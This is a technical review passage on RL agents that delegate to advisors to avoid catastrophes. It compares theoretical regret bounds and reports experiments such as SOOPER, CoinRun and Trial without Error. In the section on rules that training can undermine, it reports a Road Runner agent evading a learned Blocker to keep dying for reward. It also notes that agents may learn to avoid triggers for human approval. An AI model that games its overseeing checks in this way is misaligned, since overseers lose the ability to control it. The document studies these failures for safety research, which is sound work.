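| Benchmark | Optimal policy on its own path | Advisor on the agent's inputs | Advisor on its own path | Advisor from the agent's history | Best advisor from the agent's history |
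| Demand on the advisor | No avoidable fatal action, and the best action with probability above ε | Same choice for the same input, from a learnable class | Same choice for the same state, from a learnable class | Policy on a countable list, and never causes the event | Never causes the event |
| What the agent must know | Finite list of hypotheses, rewards, γ | Policy class, T, distances | Policy class, T, distances | Priors over environments and advisors | Prior over all programs |
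| Regret | (1 − γ)^(1/4), scaled | T^(−1/(2n+2)) in total | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in total | Shortfall goes to zero, no rate | T^(2/3) · ln T for squared shortfalls |
| Delegations | (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Probability goes to zero, no rate | T^(2/3) · ln T |
| Computation | Checks every hypothesis on each step | Slow for large policy classes | Slow for large policy classes | Very slow approximation | Not computable |

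With one-dimensional states, the total regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent is of order T^(3/4), and the regret of Kosoy's agent, without the scaling, has the same exponent in the effective horizon. The regret row still can't be used to rank the results, because Plaut and colleagues' agent approaches its advisor's performance, while Kosoy's approaches that of the best possible policy. With the ten slot machines and an advisor who picks at random, those two targets differ by 0.63 per step.

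The horizons differ too. In Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, T grows while γ stays fixed, so an agent with γ = 0.99 always looks about 100 steps ahead. In Kosoy's, γ approaches 1, so the agent has to succeed at ever longer plans. The two aren't comparable even if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is set equal to T, because one term in Ebtekar and Cohen's bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. That term would then grow as T³, while the largest possible total is only T.

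The catastrophe result is the only one in the table whose total regret goes to zero. It isn't necessarily the strongest guarantee, because its regret doesn't include the harm of moving somewhere more dangerous, as with the robot on the mountain road. Plaut and colleagues' result for reward includes this harm, but the total regret it allows grows with T.

### Three ways to judge an untried action

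An agent that must avoid traps while rarely delegating will sometimes have to take an action that nobody has tried in that exact situation, so it needs a reason to think the action is safe. For example, a delivery robot might reach a wooden bridge it has never seen, after its advisor has crossed several others.

Kosoy's agent crosses this bridge if, under every hypothesis the agent still considers, the advisor might cross it. The bridge doesn't have to resemble the others, because the hypotheses can connect very different situations. For example, seeing the advisor drive onto a wooden pier could rule out the hypothesis that the advisor avoids wooden structures. But someone has to supply a finite list of hypotheses, one of which describes both the environment and the advisor exactly. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the world already produce a list of about a million hypotheses.

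Plaut and colleagues' agent crosses a new bridge if its learned policy proposes crossing and the bridge is similar enough to one that the advisor crossed when asked. The agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects whatever makes a bridge dangerous, but it doesn't need a theory of bridges. The amount of advice it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids crossing if this would be the first event of some kind that has a short description. Every crossing is the first of some kind, so the length of the description matters. "The first crossing of a wooden bridge" is short, so a moderately large L may be enough to make the agent delegate. "The first crossing of a bridge with 1,417 nails on a wet Tuesday" takes more bits, so the agent ignores it unless L is much larger. The method doesn't need a hand-written list or a measure of distance, but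 it depends on a prior over all programs that no computer can calculate exactly.

Each method has a cost that grows exponentially, and the bounds allow a rough comparison with constants and logarithms left out:

- With twenty yes-or-no unknowns, Kosoy's bound needs an effective horizon of about 10^40 steps to guarantee a scaled regret of 0.1.
- With twenty-dimensional states, the bound of Plaut and colleagues needs about 10^42 steps for an average regret of 0.1.
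- To rule out events with twenty-bit descriptions, L must be about a million, and Ebtekar and Cohen's bound then needs about 10^42 steps to bring the average squared shortfall down to 0.01.

The figures are close partly by coincidence, and they are upper bounds on different quantities. They are still some evidence that none of the three methods is both general and efficient. Any of the methods could do much better on a problem with helpful structure, such as a short list of plausible hypotheses or states that vary in only one or two important ways.

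None of the methods protects against a danger that leaves no trace in what the agent observes, such as a wooden bridge whose planks are rotten underneath. Kosoy and Plaut et al. both exclude this case by assuming that the agent sees the full state. Ebtekar and Cohen allow hidden states, but their safety result covers only events that a program could recognise from the history. Once an advisor has crossed enough sound wooden bridges, crossing a rotten one that looks the same is no longer a new kind of event.

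### Why only one guarantee goes beyond the advisor

To outperform its advisor reliably, an agent needs to know which actions earn more and have reason to think those actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues' agent never uses rewards, but seeing them would not be enough, because its advisor always makes the same choice in the same state. The advice therefore supports only one action in each state, so the agent has no safe alternatives to compare.

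Ebtekar and Cohen's agent and its predecessor, Cohen and Hutter's agent, both use rewards, and either may outperform its advisor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the advisor tosses a coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. They prove that their agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so it earns more than the advisor's average of 0.75. But neither paper guarantees an improvement in general. The best action may be one that no advisor has taken, in which case the agent's caution discourages it from trying that action.

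Kosoy's guarantee is stronger because the theorem assumes more about the advisor. An ε-sane advisor sometimes takes the best action, so that action passes the agent's safety check under the true hypothesis. The agent can then improve on the advisor by learning to take that action every time.

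## Whether the guarantees carry over to deep learning agents

A deep learning agent chooses its actions with a neural network, which doesn't come with a list of hypotheses or a reliable measure of distance between states. For the guarantees to cover it, designers must find a substitute for the posterior or the policy class, and a signal for when earlier advice still applies. They also need an advisor who is safe wherever the agent ends up, and a delegation rule that keeps working as the agent learns. Researchers have tested parts of this in video games, on simulated robots and on a real race car. Networks did fairly well at estimating risk in tasks that reset after each attempt, but often failed to detect that the agent needed advice.

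### Substitutes for the posterior

Plaut and colleagues' theorems need a class of policies that contains the advisor's and has a finite dimension. A designer could use every policy that a network of a given size can represent. That class typically has a finite VC dimension, but it can equal or exceed the number of weights, and the regret bound grows with it. With a million weights and one-dimensional states, the bound for reward guarantees nothing until the horizon passes roughly 10²⁴ steps. Kosoy's finite list of exact hypotheses has no obvious counterpart in a network.

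A common practical substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task separately. Their predictions tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to differ elsewhere, so the disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble that predicts the next state. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy that is safe but mediocre, such as one trained in a simulator. The agent explores with a more ambitious policy and falls back on the conservative one when the risk is too high. The conservative policy acts as the advisor, but it is a program and can answer instantly.

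Every step in this setting has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted, must stay within a budget. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the conservative policy. It also adds a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the ensemble's networks. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and the networks predict a further cost of 3. With a penalty of 0.5, the total is 9.5, so the agent takes the action. If the action is unfamiliar and the penalty is 2, the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over.

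Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, starting from policies trained with slightly wrong physics. Of the methods they compared, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled car, which received 60 commands per second and had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car came to earn roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In the simulated tasks where they counted handovers to the conservative policy, these became less and less frequent.

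A theorem accompanying these results assumes that the model's error bars contain the true value for every state and action. Under that assumption, with high probability, the agent respects the budget in every episode, and its regret against the best policy within the budget is sublinear in the number of episodes. Wendl and colleagues report that their ensembles gave reliable estimates in practice, but they observed this only on their own tasks and did not prove it for neural networks.

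SOOPER's agent also starts afresh after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list as open problems learning from a single run without resets and giving guarantees about particular dangerous states instead of expected total cost. The theorems on delegation address those problems, so SOOPER's success doesn't show that a network can meet the theorems' assumptions.

### An agent that ignores the coin

Plaut and colleagues' agent acts alone only if the advisor chose the same action for a similar input. For camera images, "similar" is hard to define. A greyscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions, and the bounds become useless long before that. Liaw and Plaut's bound in *Learning When Not to Learn* has the same problem, and they say it is most meaningful in low dimensions. A designer could instead measure distance in a network's internal representation, which condenses the image into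 fewer numbers but may leave out something that matters.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. The agent could ask an advisor for help, and the advisor, a second network trained on the test levels, would then choose the action.

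Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels. They first tried five signals of the agent's confidence in its choice of action, such as the probability of its most likely action. To set a threshold, they recorded each signal during ordinary play on the training levels. At the 20% setting, for instance, the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is in the lowest 20% of the recorded values.

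The agent performed better with each of the five signals than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But it mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in an unusual place, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

A threshold that would have triggered requests for help on a given share of training steps triggered them on almost the same share of test steps. An agent that found the new levels less familiar should have asked more often. Overall, the agent's confidence barely changed on the new levels, even though the change of levels made it fail.

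Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It was barely better than the confidence signals when applied to the raw images, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels, but it did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation. An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability on every step, beat all the confidence signals and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they came throughout the level, so the advisor could often help before the agent made its mistake.

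To find out how much better the timing of calls to the advisor could be, they trained two further networks directly on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the advisor should act. No real agent could train this way, but the results give a rough upper limit. Both networks far outperformed every other method, and even the advisor acting alone. The first network, which took the game image as input, called the advisor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't.

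The other network received only the agent's internal representation as input. It called the advisor on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to call the advisor near ledges, where the coin was often located in these levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the internal representation probably doesn't encode the coin. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward during training, so the agent didn't need to detect the coin.

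If they are right, local generalization, as the theorem defines it, fails here. Two scenes that differ only in where the coin is have nearly the same internal representation, so the distance between them is close to zero, yet the advisor would act differently in each. If the distance were exactly zero, no constant L could bound a nonzero loss by L times the distance. The distance between the raw images isn't zero, but it is so small that L would have to be enormous.

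A network trained to predict the next state, like those in SOOPER's ensemble, is more likely to represent everything in view. This may not help with camera images, though. In their image test, Wendl and colleagues trained the ensemble on the output of a vision network that had already learned the task, so the ensemble couldn't detect anything the vision network left out. SOOPER stayed within its budget, but the test changed the physics, not what the agent needed to see.

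### Simple signals in nineteen environments

Results from one game may not hold in others. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut also co-authored, introduced YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a benchmark for comparing methods more widely. The first version of the study, from February 2025, covers 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. In each, the agent learns an easier version of the task alone, then faces a harder or altered version with access to an advisor, a program that does well on that version.

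For each step under the advisor's control, the benchmark subtracts a fraction of the advisor's average reward per step from the agent's reward. If the fraction is 1, an agent that leaves everything to the advisor earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested six fractions and combined the results into one score, so a method has to do well with both small and large deductions.

The agent has to set its threshold before it meets the advisor or the altered task. Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold by rehearsing on the original task, with a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the advisor. This requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the altered task. They left out environments where they couldn't make the rehearsal realistic enough, and they note that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of these.

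No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking, with the rate chosen in rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In five environments, the best method was always asking, never asking, or tossing a coin at every step. Confidence signals did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, but Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, so a better-tuned detector might do as well.

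As in the CoinRun study, the researchers trained networks on the altered tasks to estimate the best achievable score. The ordinary methods fell furthest short on the robot-arm tasks. When the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest of the specially trained networks scored 0.83, which is 13.7% higher. On the other four tasks, the specially trained networks scored at least 20.9% higher than the ordinary methods, and at least 40.3% higher when the arm had to stack blocks into a pyramid.

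Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause. Choosing the threshold with full access to the altered task, instead of by rehearsal, helped little in most environments. Replacing the threshold rule with a trained network helped substantially in ten of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the rule, since a single cut-off on one score can't determine when advice is worth having. Networks given the raw observations also did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's internal features. This fits the CoinRun result that an agent trained to act alone may not represent the information it would need to decide when to ask for help.

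Simple signals did come close to the best possible score in three environments. One was LavaGap, a grid puzzle in which stepping into lava is fatal, so it resembles a trap more closely than most of the other tasks. Danesh and colleagues explain that the agent was confident on safe squares and uncertain near the edge. But the training puzzles also contained lava, and the test puzzles were just larger. Because the agent could learn about lava by dying in it and starting again, it had to recognise a danger it already knew, which is easier than noticing a new one.

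Random asking also succeeded more because of these games than because of the method. The timing of advice hardly matters if a game offers many chances to recover. But if the outcome depends on one irreversible step, an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has only a 10% chance of asking on that step.

In both studies, the agent's own policy stays fixed and the agent never learns from the advisor's actions. In the theorems, requests become rare because the agent does learn from those actions. The experiments therefore test the signal used to decide when to ask, but not the full method, and they don't show whether a network could gradually stop asking and remain safe.

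### What human advisors can do

The advisors in those studies were programs specially prepared for the test. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used people. In each of three Atari games, a person watched an agent learn for about 4.5 hours and blocked every action that was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe in that game. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

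Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe in Pong, as did shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Supervised agents caused no catastrophes in either game, while unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand in each. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, supervision reduced the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which is still about a hundred deaths per million frames.

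The human decisions contained errors. After an early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, the researchers checked its 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels. The retrained Blocker allowed one twentieth as many deaths. Some of the mistakes may have been unnecessary blocks, which do no harm. Still, the overseers were two of the study's authors, watching a slowed-down game for dangers they had defined themselves. Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, so the advisor would have to be more reliable than these overseers in much less familiar situations.

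Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time by multiplying the seconds needed per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, there would have been about 100,000 observations per catastrophe, and the same training would have taken 110 days. A safer agent causes catastrophes less often, so a person must watch it longer to collect enough examples. For a more complex game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimate at least a year.

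Delegation could avoid most of this work because the advisor only has to respond to requests. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest letting the overseer take a break while the agent is far from danger. They add that the rule for calling the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, a requirement the CoinRun agent's signals would not meet.

An agent can ask its advisor for help too late. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, but they note that in Pong the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. If an agent asks only after such an error, even a perfect advisor can't help. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this by checking every action against its list of hypotheses before taking it, but a neural network has no such list.

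The number of questions is a further obstacle. If a company ran 30,000 agents and each asked one question an hour, it would need 500 people, each answering one question a minute.

Some robotics researchers are trying to automate the advisor's work. In most earlier systems for training robots with human help, an operator watches the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second learned agent that does these jobs and also decides when to return control, with a person as backup. This could save a lot of human time, but the second agent learns during the same training as the robot's policy, so someone still has to show that it recognises danger early enough.

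### Rules that training can undermine

In the theorems, the delegation rule is part of the algorithm, so the agent always follows it. Designers of deep learning agents can get much the same effect by putting the rule in ordinary software around the network, as all the experiments with thresholds and fallback policies do. The network then can't override the rule, but it can learn to reach situations in which the rule doesn't trigger.

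The early Blocker in Road Runner failed for this reason. Agents in that game tend to learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they can score more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and for a long time deaths were mostly rare. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision, even though the Blocker was still running.

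Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching at random for inputs on which the Blocker fails. Some learned overseers are harder to defeat. In Pong, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, but that catastrophe was simple enough to learn from 120 examples.

Plaut and colleagues' agent isn't under this pressure, because it ignores rewards and only imitates its advisor. Kosoy's agent seeks reward, but its safety check is correct as long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis. An agent that seeks reward and relies on a learned safety check has neither protection.

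SOOPER is partly exposed to the same problem. The agent trains inside its learned model, where a run ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over. Wendl and colleagues intend this to teach the agent to avoid handovers when it can safely get more reward on its own. But if the ensemble underestimates a danger, the same training can steer the agent towards it. Unlike the Blocker, SOOPER has some defence against this because it updates its model with real data after every episode. However, the update corrects an error only after the agent has acted on it, which is soon enough in a task with resets but may be too late where there are traps.

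Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to avoid danger by itself, so that the external rule could be removed. They penalised the agent for catastrophes without blocking them, and it never stopped causing them. They traced the problem in Pong to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it has learned about situations it no longer meets. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting forbidden actions completely only when the researchers froze the network's weights and made it always take its most probable action.

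A learned habit of asking for help could fade in the same way. The theorems require requests to become ever rarer, so a network that keeps learning would get less practice at making them. This matters for agents built on language models, whose requests for help may just be text the model writes. If software paused the agent for approval, the agent wouldn't need to remember to ask, but it might still learn to avoid whatever triggers the pause, as the Road Runner agent did.

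### How much the gap matters

The best argument for optimism is that Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs little more than a score for how unfamiliar an input is and a way to learn the advisor's policy, so designers can replace either with better versions as they become available. In the CoinRun experiments, the networks trained on the test levels outperformed the advisor while relying on it for only a minority of steps, which shows how much well-timed advice could achieve.

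Real agents may also learn much faster than the bounds suggest. SOOPER's regret bound over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about its environment from N episodes. A bound above N would be almost uninformative, and ignoring constants, this one is below N only if Γ is less than N^(1/7), which is about 2.1 for 200 episodes. Yet in a navigation task limited to 200 episodes, SOOPER learned faster than the alternatives and kept within its cost limit. The bounds on delegation could be just as loose for ordinary problems.

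But the bounds overestimate how long an agent takes to learn when the assumptions hold. The CoinRun agent failed because an assumption didn't hold, and it would have kept missing the coin however loose the bound was. To answer this objection, optimists would need a score that rises when something newly important appears, even if it never affected the reward in training. Neither confidence nor Deep SVDD did this reliably.

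Sceptics also worry about harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable. The theorems add up small risks, but a deep learning agent that judges each step separately would not. SOOPER partly remedies this by keeping a running total. Suppose every step does 0.2 units of harm, the budget is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. A rule that rejects only steps with more than 0.25 units of harm would never intervene, while SOOPER would hand over control by the 69th step.

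Whether the remedy works depends on how large the harm is at each step, because SOOPER discounts later costs. A harm of 0.09 units per step never brings the discounted total above 9, so it could continue indefinitely without using up the budget. The total also resets to zero at the start of each episode, even if the damage remains. Finally, the method needs a cost that can be measured at every step, so gradual corruption of a sensor or of the advisor's judgement adds nothing to the total unless the designers measure it.
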